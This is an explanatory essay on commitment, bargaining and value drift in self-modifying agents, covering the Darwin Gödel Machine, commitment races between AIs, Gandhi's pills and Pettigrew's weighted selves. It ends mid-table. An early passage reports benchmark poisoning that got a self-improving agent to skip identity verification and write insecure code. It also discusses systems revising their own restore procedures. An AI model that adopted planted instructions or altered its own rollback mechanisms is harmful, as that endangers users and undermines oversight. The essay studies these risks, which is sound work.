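These comparisons measure how well the best version solves programming tasks. They do not test whether a version would want to go back, because no version has that choice. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed procedure outside the agent maintains the archive and picks the parents, and the agent cannot modify it. The archive keeps earlier versions available, and an agent's unwillingness to return to one cannot stop the procedure from picking it. If the agents ran the archive themselves, a version with new goals could leave its ancestors in storage, as the murderous Gandhi would leave the antidote untaken. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, warn that a system able to revise its own improvement process might also revise the procedure for restoring old versions.

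The procedure must also be able to recognise bad changes. *Hyperagents* (2026) describes a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine in which the part that proposes changes can itself change. Pu and colleagues report that Roesner and Kohno planted misleading tasks in such a system's benchmark, which led it to add a standing instruction to skip verifying a website's identity. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark. An archived ancestor without the instruction could have helped only if the scoring gave the system a reason to return to it. The obstacle here is epistemic, because coding tasks that never test security give the system no evidence that the change was bad.

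The Darwin Gödel Machine did not face the strategic obstacle because it ran in an isolated environment, where nobody else was planning around what a version would do. If others had been, an archive of earlier versions would not have removed the obstacle, just as the prospector's antidote would not undo the neighbour's purchase of land in another valley.

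## The value of committing first

Archiving old versions and waiting both keep options open, but an agent can sometimes do better by giving options up when other agents are making their own plans.

### Throwing out the steering wheel

In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Each wants the other to be the one who swerves, but a crash is the worst outcome for both. In this table, the first number in each cell is the first driver's utility and the second number is the second driver's:

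| | Second driver swerves | Second driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| First driver swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| First driver goes straight | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

A driver does better by going straight if the other driver will swerve, and by swerving if the other won't. Suppose the first driver throws the steering wheel out of the window while the second is watching. The first driver can no longer swerve, so the second can get −1 by swerving or −10 by going straight. The second driver therefore swerves, and the first wins.

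*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) describes the same tactic in ordinary commerce. A buyer wants a house that is worth $20,000 to him, and the seller knows it. The buyer would like to pay $16,000, but the seller doesn't believe he would walk away from a higher price. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. At a price of $17,000 the house would now cost him $22,000, so he would walk away. A seller who prefers $16,000 to no sale has to accept.

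The seller might still pay the third party to cancel the bet. If the buyer could instead take a pill that made him hate paying more than $16,000, the seller would have no third party to pay.

A commitment of this kind works only if the other side learns of it in time and believes it. *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) found that the advantage of moving first disappears if the second player's view of the move is even slightly noisy. If the second player is already sure what the first will do, they treat any sign to the contrary as an observation error and ignore it, so the first player gains nothing by moving differently.

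Both sides may also commit at once. Schelling imagines people bargaining by post, where an offer binds its writer once signed but the other party learns of it only when the letter arrives. If two letters with incompatible demands cross, no sale is possible.

Suppose each driver decides whether to throw out the wheel before seeing what the other has done, and that both will swerve if both keep their wheels. Let p be the probability that the other driver throws theirs out. Throwing out your own is worth

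(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−10) = 1 − 11p

If the other driver throws out their steering wheel with probability p, keeping yours is worth −p on average, because you can still swerve when you see that they can't. Throwing yours out is better when p is below 0.1. If both drivers think the other is that unlikely to do it, both will throw out their wheels and crash.

### The prospector under pressure

In the example with two pills, waiting a year for the railway company's announcement was worth 9 to the prospector, and taking pill A at once was worth 6.8. Now suppose a neighbour wants the spring on the prospector's land and can threaten a long feud. An undecided prospector would hand over the spring and lose k in value. Either pill would make the threat useless, since a contented hermit wouldn't mind the feud and a devoted parent wouldn't give away the family's water, so a neighbour who knows the prospector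 has taken a pill makes no threat.

Waiting is now worth 9 − k, where k is what the neighbour takes from an undecided agent. Taking pill A at once is therefore better when k is greater than 2.2, which is what being able to postpone the choice was worth before the neighbour came along.

But a permanent change of character is a drastic way to protect a spring. If the prospector could lease the spring to someone else for the year at a cost of b, waiting would be worth 9 − b. The lease is the best choice if b is less than both k and 2.2. An agent under pressure should therefore look first for a commitment that removes only the option its rival is exploiting.

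The prospector also has to act before the neighbour does. As Schelling points out, obstinacy protects a victim only if it is evident before the other side commits to the threat. If the neighbour has already sworn to start a feud unless the prospector gives up the spring, taking a pill then leads to the feud.

### Information that does harm

Good's theorem on the value of free information does not cover cases where other people respond to what the agent knows or could do with that knowledge.

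Suppose the seller of the house tells an agent to accept no less than $19,000, then goes to sea, and the buyer knows that nobody can reach the seller to change the instruction. A bet that stops the buyer from paying more than $16,000 would now only lose him the house, so he doesn't make it, and he pays $19,000. If the seller had been at home to hear about the bet, the buyer would have made it and paid $16,000, so being reachable would have cost the seller $3,000.

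The harm here comes from being able to act on the news. Schelling's example is police officers who carry numbered traffic tickets they can't erase. Once an officer has written down a car's licence number, the driver has no reason to make threats, because the officer can't give in to them. Merely having information can also be dangerous. A hostage who has seen the kidnapper's face is at greater risk than one who hasn't, even if the hostage would never tell anyone.

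### How much uncertainty is too much

Economists have studied the same choice in firms that can invest before their rivals do or wait to see what demand will be. Spencer and Brander (1992), in *Pre-commitment and flexibility*, found that, with linear demand and costs, a firm should give up the chance to move first if demand is uncertain enough.

A small example shows where such a threshold comes from. Two miners sell ore in the same town, and digging costs them nothing. The price per tonne is 12 + u minus the total number of tonnes on sale, where u is a random change in demand with an average of 0 and a variance of σ². If both miners wait until they know u, each does best by digging (12 + u)/3 tonnes. Each then earns the square of that amount, which averages

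16 + σ²/9

Suppose instead that one miner commits to x tonnes before anyone knows u. The other sees this, waits to learn u, and then digs (12 + u − x)/2. The first miner earns x(12 − x)/2 on average, which is highest when x = 6, and that commitment earns 18. Moving first is therefore better only if σ² is less than 18. (If the price formula starts from a instead of 12, the condition is σ² < a²/8.)

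| Possible changes in demand, equally likely | Variance | Commit first | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3 or −3 | 9 | 18 | 17 |
| +6 or −6 | 36 | 18 | 20 |

If both miners commit to 6 tonnes without knowing about each other, the average price falls to 0 and they earn nothing on average, like the two bargainers whose letters crossed.

In *Rivalry in uncertain export markets* (Dewit and Leahy, 2004), two exporting firms each choose whether to invest early in capital that lowers their production costs. A firm that invests early buys more capital than would minimise its costs, because this discourages its rival from producing. For the case in the paper's diagrams, the formulas imply that if demand is nearly certain and there is no subsidy, each firm earns more by investing early, whatever the other does. But when both invest early, each earns about 0.5% less than if both had waited.

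They also consider a government that sets an export subsidy before the firms decide. Under moderate uncertainty, the government may choose a lower subsidy than it otherwise would, to stop its own firm from investing early. The government's early move already gives the firm an advantage over its rival, so the firm can stay flexible.

### The commitment race

The firms in these models know who their rivals are and how uncertain demand is. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) considers agents that may know neither, and argues that they have an incentive to commit much too soon.

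Kokotajlo's argument is about consequentialists, meaning agents that choose only by expected consequences and don't care how their options arose. A consequentialist will threaten anyone it expects to give in, and will give in to a credible threat if resisting would be worse. When two consequentialists meet, the one that committed first can therefore get much more than the other.

Kokotajlo uses "first" to mean first in the order of learning rather than in time. Suppose the neighbour decides in May whether to threaten the prospector, and the prospector resolves in June never to give up the spring. If the neighbour foresaw this resolution in April, the prospector committed first in this sense, because the neighbour had to take the resolution into account, while the prospector made it without thinking about the neighbour at all.

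An agent can lose the advantage of committing first by working out what another agent will commit to. It can learn this as easily through careful thought as through spying, so it has a reason to commit before thinking much about other agents. Becoming updateless is an especially sweeping way to commit, because it amounts to making many commitments at once.

People can rarely bind themselves this firmly. Kokotajlo's example is the fictional Inigo Montoya, who devotes his life to revenge, but it took his father's murder to make him do it. A program could commit itself just as firmly by changing its own code, and anyone able to read the code would believe the commitment.

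The danger is that agents will make such commitments without knowing about each other. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that think briefly about the problem and then modify themselves to punish bullies heavily. One counts any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. They meet many years later and fight an all-out war.

Both solutions are rules for dividing the gains from an agreement. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the two parties' gains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain from any acceptable agreement, and makes that fraction as large as possible.

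Suppose X and Y can share 100 tonnes of ore if they agree on a division, and get nothing otherwise. X can use all of it, but Y can use only 50 tonnes. Each tonne that a party can use is worth 1 to it.

| Rule | X's share | Y's share | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 50 | 50 | 50 × 50 = 2,500 is the highest possible product |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 66.7 | 33.3 | Each gets two-thirds of its maximum |

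If X has fixed on the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and Y on the Nash solution, they demand a total of 116.7 tonnes, and each regards the other as a bully. If they swapped solutions, they would demand only 83.3 tonnes, and their demands would not conflict.

Neither has made an obvious mistake. If Y could use all the ore, both rules would give 50 tonnes to each. Under the Nash solution, Y's limit makes no difference, because it only rules out divisions other than the equal one. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, the limit weakens Y's claim. An agent might need to think for a long time to decide which rule is fairer, or to realise that others could disagree.

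The agents would do better as a group if they all learned more before committing, but each does better by committing a little earlier than the rest. Kokotajlo is not certain that this is a big problem and does not claim that disaster is the default outcome.

### Reputation and refusal

One objection is that threats and ruinous fights are fairly rare among people, partly because anyone who gives in to one bully attracts others. Suppose a victim loses 1 each time they give in and 10 if they fight, but fighting once ends the threats. A victim who would face ten more threats after giving in to the first does better to fight it.

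Kokotajlo agrees that reputation is usually enough when the stakes are low. But a threat might be so severe that the victim gives in anyway, and an AI system might not believe that other powerful agents will learn of its weakness and exploit it. Formal work has not settled the matter. *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, for example, assumes that only two agents interact at a time, which leaves out reputation.

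Reputation can also make people less willing to compromise. Schelling describes a union negotiating with many employers. The union can credibly refuse to concede to one employer because the others would hear of it, whereas an employer that deals with no other union has no such excuse.

A different reply is that a sensible agent need not give in to someone just because that person committed first. Suppose two people can share $10 if they agree on a split. One demands $6, and the other thinks $5 each is fair. If the second person accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6, the demand earns slightly less than $5 on average, so the first person would do better to ask for $5. The second person would likewise accept a demand for $9 with a probability slightly below 5/9. Committing earlier doesn't help the first person, because the chance of refusal depends only on the size of the demand.

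When this policy fails to deter a $6 demand, accepting the remaining $4 five times in six yields an average of $3.33, less than the $4 from always accepting. The policy deters only people who take it into account. Someone who committed to demanding $6 without considering how others would respond will keep demanding it.

Both sides can reason this way. A person who sincerely thinks $6 is their fair share can resolve to hold out for it and hope others will adjust. When that person meets someone who thinks $5 is fair, slightly more than one deal in six fails. The policy doesn't eliminate conflict between different ideas of fairness, but losing about a sixth of the deals is much better than all-out conflict.

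When people propose a better commitment, Kokotajlo replies that the race may push agents to commit before they think of it. An agent that rushed into commitments for this reason might fall for so many other bad arguments for haste that it could never hurt anyone. Kokotajlo hopes so, but does not want to rely on it.

### Whether there is any hurry

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 forum post about artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), argues that agents don't have to rush. According to the post, an agent can think for as long as it likes, provided it commits before it reads the other side's commitment. These agents read a commitment by simulating whoever made it. The only other deadline comes when an agent has put so much computation into its decision that the other side can no longer simulate it.

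Each agent still has to guess what the other will demand, so the post suggests punishments that grow with the size of the conflict. Suppose two agents each commit to taking 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes beyond 49%, then destroys another 0.5% of the pie for every 1% by which its own share falls short of 51%. These punishments reduce both shares, which leads to further punishment until each share settles at 47%.

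The second punishment is meant to discourage greed. Without it, an agent could demand 70% in the hope of meeting someone who asks for only 30%. Against an opponent who demands 51%, the agent would still get 49%, as much as it could have got by asking for less.

How well this works depends on how good the guesses are. If both agents demand d% under the same rule, each keeps (200 − 3d)% as long as that is positive:

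| Each demands | Each keeps | Destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 47% | 6% |
| 55% | 35% | 30% |
| 60% | 20% | 60% |

The last row is plausible. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource before either can check what the other has done. The April 2025 post assumes that superintelligent agents would usually guess much better than this.

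The harder problem is an opponent that issues an ultimatum and makes itself as unresponsive as a rock. Punishing a rock achieves nothing, so it seems better to accept its terms, which gives agents a reason to become rocks. One commenter on the post replies that refusing punishes the earlier decision to become a rock, not the rock itself. If unfair agents often turned themselves into rocks and hid where the rocks came from, others would learn to suspect every rock and refuse its terms.

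The post's author originally replied that no powerful agent could become a rock and be sure that others would know about it before they made their own commitments. A few days later, the author found a possibly fatal flaw in this reply. Suppose an agent adds an exception to its commitment and will give in to anyone who became a rock before realising that the agent would make this exception. The exception saves the agent from pointless fights. It also seems to create no new rocks, because it excludes anyone who became a rock to benefit from it. But if agents have good reason to add the exception, then becoming a rock early is a winning strategy for those who don't know that it is one, and the race to commit first may begin again.

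The author now claims only that graded punishments could stop a small overlap between demands from growing into a disaster, and thinks the commenter's account of why agents would settle on fair demands may be better. That account requires an agent's policy of refusal to influence others that have never simulated it, perhaps because simpler minds can imagine some of its reasoning. Refusing rocks makes them rarer if this kind of influence is common. If it is rare, an agent loses almost nothing by making the exception, and the agents that committed before thinking about it come out ahead.

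## Why the order of changes matters, and whose preferences judge them

In a commitment race, rivals push an agent to change itself too early. Even without rivals or a deadline, an agent can go wrong by making many small changes, each of which makes the next one look acceptable.

### A hundred small pills

Gandhi refused the pill that would have made him want to kill. In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, Scott Alexander (2012) imagines that someone offers Gandhi $1 million to take a weaker pill, which lowers his reluctance to murder by 1%. With 99% of his old reluctance, Gandhi would still be very unlikely to hurt anyone, and he could give the money to charity, so he accepts. The person then repeats the offer.

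Original Gandhi might be willing to go down to 95% of his pacifism and no further. But 95%-Gandhi decides whether to take the sixth pill, and he cares a little less about pacifism and thinks 90% would be tolerable. If every Gandhi accepts successors up to 5% more murderous than himself, the series ends with a Gandhi who kills everyone he meets.

A simple model shows how this happens. There are 100 pills, each pays 1, and every self counts n further pills as a loss of n²/20. To whoever is choosing, n more pills are therefore worth

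n − n²/20

The original Gandhi would most like to take 10 pills, which he values at 5. He values 20 pills at 0 and 100 at −400. He counts a loss of 0.05 from the first pill, 0.95 from the tenth and 1.05 from the eleventh, which is more than the eleventh pays. But the Gandhi who has already taken ten measures losses from his new values, so he counts a loss of only 0.05 from the eleventh.

| How Gandhi chooses | Pills taken | Value to original Gandhi |
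|---|---|---|
| Each self looks one pill ahead | 100 | −400 |
| Each self foresees what later selves will do, and stops when indifferent (sophisticated) | 0 | 0 |
| Later selves carry out the first self's plan (resolute) | 10 | 5 |

Looking further ahead doesn't help if the agent doesn't keep to its plan. A Gandhi who always means to take ten more pills and then stop will also take all 100, because after each pill he makes a new plan.

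The sophisticated Gandhi works backwards from the last pill. Taking n more pills is worth n − n²/20, which is positive when n is below 20, so a self with fewer than 20 pills left will take them all. A self who has taken 80 pills stops, because going on would mean taking exactly 20 more, which is worth 0. The same reasoning gives earlier stopping points at 60, 40 and 20. The original Gandhi sees that taking one pill would lead him to take 20, so he takes none.

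He avoids disaster but loses the 5 he could have had, and the result is fragile. Whether he should take the first pill depends on what his selves do when indifferent and on how many pills the seller has. If every self went on when indifferent, the stopping points would be 79, 58, 37 and 16, and he would take 16 pills, worth 3.2. If every self stopped when indifferent but the seller had 110 pills, the first stopping point would be 10, which is where he wants to stop.

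### Oaths and fences

Alexander suggests that Gandhi fence off part of the slope, either by swearing to take only five pills or by giving his most valuable possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes a sixth. In the model, the best place for the fence is at ten pills. No later self can gain more than 5, by his own count, from going on, so a forfeit worth more than 5 to him will stop him. The forfeit has to be something he will still care about by then. The threat of a stranger's death, for example, would deter Gandhi less after every pill.

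It matters when he builds the fence. Suppose he can make a binding promise to take ten more pills and then stop. If he makes it at the start, he ends up with 10 pills. If he makes it after the tenth pill, he ends up with 20. In general, a promise made k pills late leads to k + 10 pills, which original Gandhi values at

5 − k²/20

If he is five pills late, he loses 1.25, and if he is ten pills late, he loses the whole 5. Step size also matters. Original Gandhi would refuse to take all 100 pills at once, since he values that at −400, but he accepts them one at a time.

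A fence can sometimes work without a forfeit. Alexander describes playing a computer game on a work night. At midnight, ten more minutes of play seem worth more than ten minutes of sleep. The same is true at 12:10, and so on until sunrise. The passing of time has much the same effect as a pill that changes the player's values, because the player gives extra weight to the next few minutes. The player can resist by treating the choice at midnight as one between stopping now and playing all night.

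This works because midnight is a Schelling point, a place to draw a line that stands out from others, though it may be arbitrary. In the model, if the self at ten pills believes that no later fence will hold once he has broken this one, he expects to go on to 100. He values that at −315, so he stops. If he expects to stop at 20, going on is worth 5 to him, so he breaks the fence. For the fence to hold, ten therefore has to look special to him in a way that 20 does not.

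### No common ranking

Each step is consistent with expected utility theory, because each self knows what the next pill will do and correctly values it at 0.95. But the original Gandhi prefers ending with 10 pills to ending with 20, while the self at 10 pills prefers 20 to 10, so no single utility function can represent both preferences. Adding up the steps doesn't produce one either, since a hundred gains of 0.95 come to 95, while the original Gandhi values the whole series at −400.

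The philosopher Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer looks similar but has a different cause. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on dynamic choice, a person wears a device that delivers an electric current at any of 1,001 settings. Once a week they can move up one setting and receive $10,000, but they can never permanently go back. They can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so they always prefer the next one. Yet they would rather be at setting 0 than rich and in agony at setting 1,000.

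The self-torturer's preferences are circular but never change, so the self-torturer can recognise the last setting as a disaster by a standard they have had all along. Gandhi regrets nothing after the hundredth pill, because each pill changes his preferences, though they are well ordered at every stage. The entry sets aside agents that change so much that they keep no lasting concerns, because inconsistency over time may be inevitable for them. An agent that can rewrite its goals may be one of these, and then someone has to choose whose preferences to use as the standard.

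### The present self

An agent could judge every option by the preferences it has when it chooses. Everitt and colleagues' realistic agents do this, and judging this way gives the original Gandhi his reason to build a fence.

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, tests the idea with the case of Erik, whose pension scheme offers him a trip to a high-speed theme park when he is ninety, for £50 now. Erik would love the trip today but probably won't at ninety. If he decided only by his present taste for fast rides, he would pay. However, he may also care today about whether he will enjoy himself at ninety, in which case keeping the £50 fits his present preferences better. A person can therefore take later preferences into account while still deciding by present ones. The original Gandhi knows what the last Gandhi will enjoy but does not want to provide it.

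The rule's advice changes as each later self becomes the present self. Under the rule, the original Gandhi should commit to refusing the eleventh pill, but once he has taken ten, he should break that commitment if he can.

Defenders of time-slice rationality, such as the philosopher Brian Hedden, accept this. They hold that every basic requirement of rationality concerns how an agent's attitudes and acts fit together at one time. Doody (2019) sets out the main argument for this view in *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality*. To be rational is to do what makes most sense from your own perspective, and what you wanted last week is not part of your perspective now. Advice that depends on facts you can't consult is like advice to buy the winning lottery ticket. You can follow the rule "carry out the plan you now believe you made", but that is a rule about your present beliefs.

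Some sequences of choices still look irrational. In one of Doody's examples, a person pays a nickel to swap a banana for an apple, then another nickel to swap back. In another, a game show contestant puts a $50 voucher in the box that holds a beach holiday, then comes to prefer skiing and takes the other box, which holds a skiing holiday but no voucher. Each choice made sense at the time, but taking the skiing holiday with the voucher would have been better.

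Doody compares this with a contestant who loses the voucher by guessing wrongly which box holds which holiday, and who doesn't seem irrational. He explains the difference by saying that people have a standing desire to tell plausible, flattering stories about themselves. The contestant who changed their mind could have hidden the change by taking the beach holiday. By not doing so, they failed to serve a desire they still had. The unlucky guesser had no such way to hide what happened. Doody argues only that our reaction to such cases doesn't refute the time-slice view, not that the view is true.

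If original Gandhi foresees that his later selves will look only one pill ahead, then on this view taking the first pill without a fence is a mistake when he takes it, because it is worth −400 by his present preferences. This conclusion doesn't require a rule about consistency over time. But the view gives the self at ten pills no reason to stop if the only thing against continuing is an old plan. Original Gandhi therefore has to give up some value for a fence, whereas a resolute agent gets the full 5 without one.

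### The successor

Perhaps the self who will live with the result should judge it. People often reason this way, as when they decide to go for a run because they expect to be glad they did.

The obvious objection is that a change of values can make a person approve of the change afterwards. After the last pill, Gandhi is glad to have taken them all. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, reports a similar worry about nudges, the mild steering by governments that Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler have defended. One test of a nudge is whether the people it steers approve of it by their own judgement. Sunstein and the philosopher L. A. Paul point out that if a nudge changes people's values, they may approve of it afterwards only because their values have changed.

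Sometimes the successor's preferences don't help someone decide. Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, considers someone who will prefer being single if they marry, and being married if they stay single. Whichever they choose, their successor will prefer the other option.

Pettigrew finds a subtler fault in the test of whether I would be glad of my choice afterwards. Suppose I am choosing between a bleak novel and a frothy one, and whichever I read will absorb me so much that I'll be glad I chose it. After the bleak novel, I would rate having read it at 2 and having read the frothy one at 1. After the frothy novel, I would rate having read it at 8 and having read the bleak one at 5. Both choices pass the test, but according to Pettigrew I should compare the 2 with the 8, the ratings each later self would give the book it had read. If I am indifferent between the novels now, I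 should read the frothy one.

The successor's view deserves some weight, because gradual change is not always corruption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes how two people may meet for coffee, then for dinner, and find decades later that the relationship has transformed what they want from life. No single step caused that change, and a rule against becoming anyone their earlier selves would not recognise might have ended the relationship at dinner.

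An agent may also want its values to change. In Pettigrew's example, Giang cares only for serious books, films and conversation, but would like to care a little more for frivolity, as his friend Gail does. Judged by his preferences about his own preferences, he should spend more time with her. Those preferences settle Giang's case, but they don't settle every case, because the change can alter them too. For example, Gandhi might want to remain a pacifist, but a change that made him a killer might also make him want to remain a killer.

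### A weighted sum of selves

Pettigrew's own answer is to give every self a say. He treats a person as a group whose members are their past, present and future selves, and values an outcome at

Σ αᵢ × Uᵢ(outcome)

Here Uᵢ is the utility function of self i in that outcome, and αᵢ is that self's weight. The weights add up to 1. The agent chooses the option with the highest expected value of this sum, using its present probabilities.

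Aneri can become a police officer or a conservation officer. At present she values the police career at 3 and the conservation career at 5. If she joins the police, she will come to value conformity more and will rate her career at 10. If she goes into conservation, her values won't change and she will still rate it at 5. Suppose she ignores her past selves, and gives her present self a weight of α and her future self the rest. The police career is worth

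3α + 10(1 − α)

which is more than 5 when α is below 5/7. An Aneri who weighs both selves equally should join the police, for a value of 6.5.

The calculation requires all the selves' utilities to be on one scale, and it is hard to say what that means. Doubling every number in an agent's utility function leaves it an equally good representation of that agent's preferences. But if we doubled only the police officer's numbers, Aneri should join at any α below 15/17. Pettigrew compares combining utilities on different scales to averaging temperatures when some are in Celsius and others in Fahrenheit.

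One proposal assigns 0 to each self's worst outcome and 1 to its best. Pettigrew rejects it, using the case of Michael, who keeps imagining more horrible things that could happen. Each new horror would become the 0 on his scale and raise the scores of everything else below the best outcome, though he cares no more about those outcomes than before. Pettigrew argues that a related method can succeed, but the weighted sum is meaningless until an agent accepts some such method.

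Even with a common scale, the weights do most of the work. Suppose original Gandhi gives himself a weight of w and gives the rest to the self who will exist after the last pill he takes. That self enjoys the money and minds none of the pills. Taking N pills is then worth

N − wN²/20

and the best number is 10/w. Gandhi should take 20 pills if w is one half, and all 100 if w is one tenth or less. A self who cares nothing for the lives at stake has outvoted one who does.

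To limit this, Pettigrew suggests giving more weight to selves whose values, memories and beliefs are closer to those of the present self. The more murderous a future Gandhi would be, the less his satisfaction counts. Pettigrew draws on the philosopher Derek Parfit's story of a young Russian nobleman, a socialist, who signs a document that will give his land to the peasants. Only his wife can cancel it, and he makes her promise not to, even if he asks. Years later, he has become a conservative and asks her to cancel it. Parfit thinks she should refuse, because the man asking is in an important sense not the man to whom she made the promise, so he can't release her from it.

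But the same thought can weaken a commitment. Parfit (1973) argues in *Later selves and moral principles* that weak connections between selves reduce the hold of past commitments. The wife is bound because her husband has changed so much, but if he had made the promise himself, the same change would be a reason to think it no longer bound him. A commitment that someone else enforces is therefore more secure than a promise to act a certain way oneself.

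Weights that favour the present self also shift as time passes, so the agent's preferences may reverse. Suppose you pay a little in the morning for a ticket to one musical, prefer another by the afternoon, and pay again to switch, when you could have had the second ticket for nothing. Giving every self an equal, permanent weight would avoid this, but Pettigrew thinks it would alienate people from their own choices, since a self fifty years away would count as much as the one deciding.

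He argues instead that being open to this kind of loss does not make an agent irrational, because no fixed set of preferences does better in every situation and you have no particular reason to expect someone to offer you those two trades. This is a fair defence of the theatregoer, but it is weaker for Gandhi because he knows that the pill seller will return 99 times.

In *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, Burri (2022) objects that Pettigrew's theory gives little practical guidance, because rationality hardly restricts the weights a person gives to their different selves. In Pettigrew's example, Fernando can bind himself now to give a tenth of his pension to charity, though he knows that he will want the money for something else when he retires. Pettigrew thinks he should, since his present self deserves more weight. Burri invents Fernanda, who would now like to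 spend the money on quirky portraits but knows that she will later prefer charity. By the same reasoning, she should bind herself to buying the portraits. It seems at least as reasonable to give her later self more weight because its values are morally better. Pettigrew's theory allows this, but then a moral judgement has settled the choice before the weighted sum is calculated.

### Choices whose outcome one cannot yet value

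Aneri knows how much she would value life as a police officer, but Paul's book *Transformative Experience* (2014) is about choices where the agent doesn't know how much they would value the outcome. An experience is epistemically transformative if you can learn what it is like only by having it, and personally transformative if it changes your core preferences. Paul's main example is having a first child, which she argues is transformative in both ways.

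To maximise expected utility, a prospective parent needs to assign a utility to each outcome. Paul argues that this requires imagining what being a parent would be like for them, which they cannot do. Testimony from other parents doesn't help enough, just as a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room can't learn from books what red looks like.

Edna Ullmann-Margalit had reached a related conclusion in "Big Decisions" (2006). She considered decisions that transform the person who makes them and can't be undone, such as marrying, emigrating or leaving a religion. She argued that the usual standards of rational choice don't cover these decisions because the person has different standards before and after. Her argument would apply even if the chooser knew exactly what the new life would feel like.

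Villiger (2024) likewise separates two problems: the agent doesn't know its future preferences, and it has to decide whether to choose by its past, present or future ones. Most replies to Paul address the first problem. Some philosophers say that you can learn a good deal about parenthood by caring for a much younger sibling, much as someone who has eaten red and green grapes can guess what a yellow one is like. Others think that someone with a good imagination can work out most of what a new experience will be like.

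An agent could also assign probabilities to its future utilities. If the prospector thinks there is a 60% chance that family life will be worth 12 and a 40% chance that it will be worth 2, the expected value of family life is 8. The philosopher Sarah Moss doubts that we can always know such probabilities. Suppose half of people who give birth call the experience miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. Someone who doesn't know whether they will have an epidural can't conclude that their chance of finding the experience miraculous is a half. Before a transformative experience, you may not know which differences of this kind matter.

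These probabilities also leave out what the agent thinks of the person it might become. Randell (2023), in *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience*, points out that people who choose to transform themselves risk becoming someone they now find morally objectionable. Even if Gandhi were certain that killing would be worth 12 to his successor, that would not tempt him to become that successor.

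Steele and Stefánsson (2022), in *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, agree with Paul that this ignorance is unusual, but not that it makes rational choice impossible. They describe it as a lack of awareness. A prospective parent may be unsure which of several known outcomes will occur and also expect to discover outcomes they have never thought of, such as a kind of tiredness that still lets them function reasonably well. Awareness growth means coming to conceive of a new possibility.

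An agent that expects awareness growth can add a catch-all to its list of possible events, meaning "something I haven't thought of". To value an outcome, it asks how someone exactly like itself, but more aware, would value it. If it is unsure, it takes an average:

v(outcome) = Σ P(vᵢ⁺) × vᵢ⁺(outcome)

Each vᵢ⁺ is a value function the agent might have once it is more aware. This simple version assumes that the agent's probabilities for the events won't change and that it doesn't mind which of these value functions it ends up with. Suppose the prospector thinks that a more aware self would value the catch-all outcome of family life at 12 with probability 1/4, at 4 with probability 1/2 and at −4 with probability 1/4. The outcome's present value is the probability-weighted average, 4, even though the prospector can't describe the outcome.

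Steele and Stefánsson require the agent to defer only to a self that has become more aware and hasn't changed in ways that make it a worse judge. This answers Paul when the new experience mainly teaches the agent something. It doesn't settle what to do about the pill that creates attachment to a family, because that pill also changes what the prospector wants. The right adviser would understand family life as well as any parent and still care about what the prospector cares about now. Someone who has taken the pill understands family life but no longer has the prospector's current values, so their opinion can't simply replace the prospector's own.

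### A part that votes but no longer learns

An agent that wants its present preferences to count later could keep a copy of them in its successor. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, describes choosing a successor policy as making more and more commitments over time. He pictures the agent as a group of subagents that vote on what it does. The agent makes a commitment when it stops updating one subagent but lets it keep voting. Ngo compares this to a stop-gradient, a machine learning instruction that prevents training from changing part of a network.

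A vote is not the same as a veto. Suppose original Gandhi keeps a share w of the vote on every pill, and the current self, looking one pill ahead, has the rest. After k pills, the weighted value of the next one is

0.95 − wk/10

If the original Gandhi has the whole vote, the pills stop at 10. If he has half the vote, they stop at 19, an outcome he values at 0.95. If he has a tenth of the vote, they stop at 95, which he values at about −356. A small part of the agent with frozen values would object more strongly to every pill but still lose almost every vote.

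Ngo counts two downsides of a commitment: how often the frozen subagent votes stupidly, and how much space it takes to store. Ngo expects the second to be small for agents that become much smarter over time, but the first could be large. Ngo compares these commitments to trauma. A person whom society frightened into conformity as a child may keep obeying after better options appear, and someone who flies into a rage when mistreated deters others from mistreating them. Such reactions can protect people, but they form before people can work out better alternatives.

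The pills show what the first cost could be. Suppose that all the pills after the tenth might be duds, which pay as usual but do nothing. If they are, taking all 100 is worth 95 to original Gandhi. A frozen self with a veto would still stop at ten and collect only 5, even if the seller proved that the rest were harmless. If q is the probability that they are duds, having no veto and letting the later selves take everything is worth

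95q − 400(1 − q)

to original Gandhi. This is more than 5 only if q is above about 0.82, so the veto is worth having unless he is already fairly sure that the later pills are harmless. A part of him that kept his values but could still learn which pills were real would do better than either. It would collect the 95 if they were duds and stop at ten if they were not.

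## Choosing one policy in advance

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is an attempt to combine fixed standards with the ability to learn. A UDT agent always acts on the policy that was best according to its prior. That policy may include responses to new evidence, but the evidence never changes how the agent ranks policies. If this works, the agent doesn't need separate commitments such as oaths, fences or frozen subagents, which are useful only to agents with a worse decision theory.

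### Agents that cannot bind themselves

Philosophers reached a similar proposal through a dispute about who or what is at fault when an agent that can't bind itself comes to grief. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, describe a gambler who meets a stranger with a fair coin. The stranger will toss it until it lands tails, and offers an endless series of bets on when that will happen:

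| | Gambler loses | Gambler wins | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
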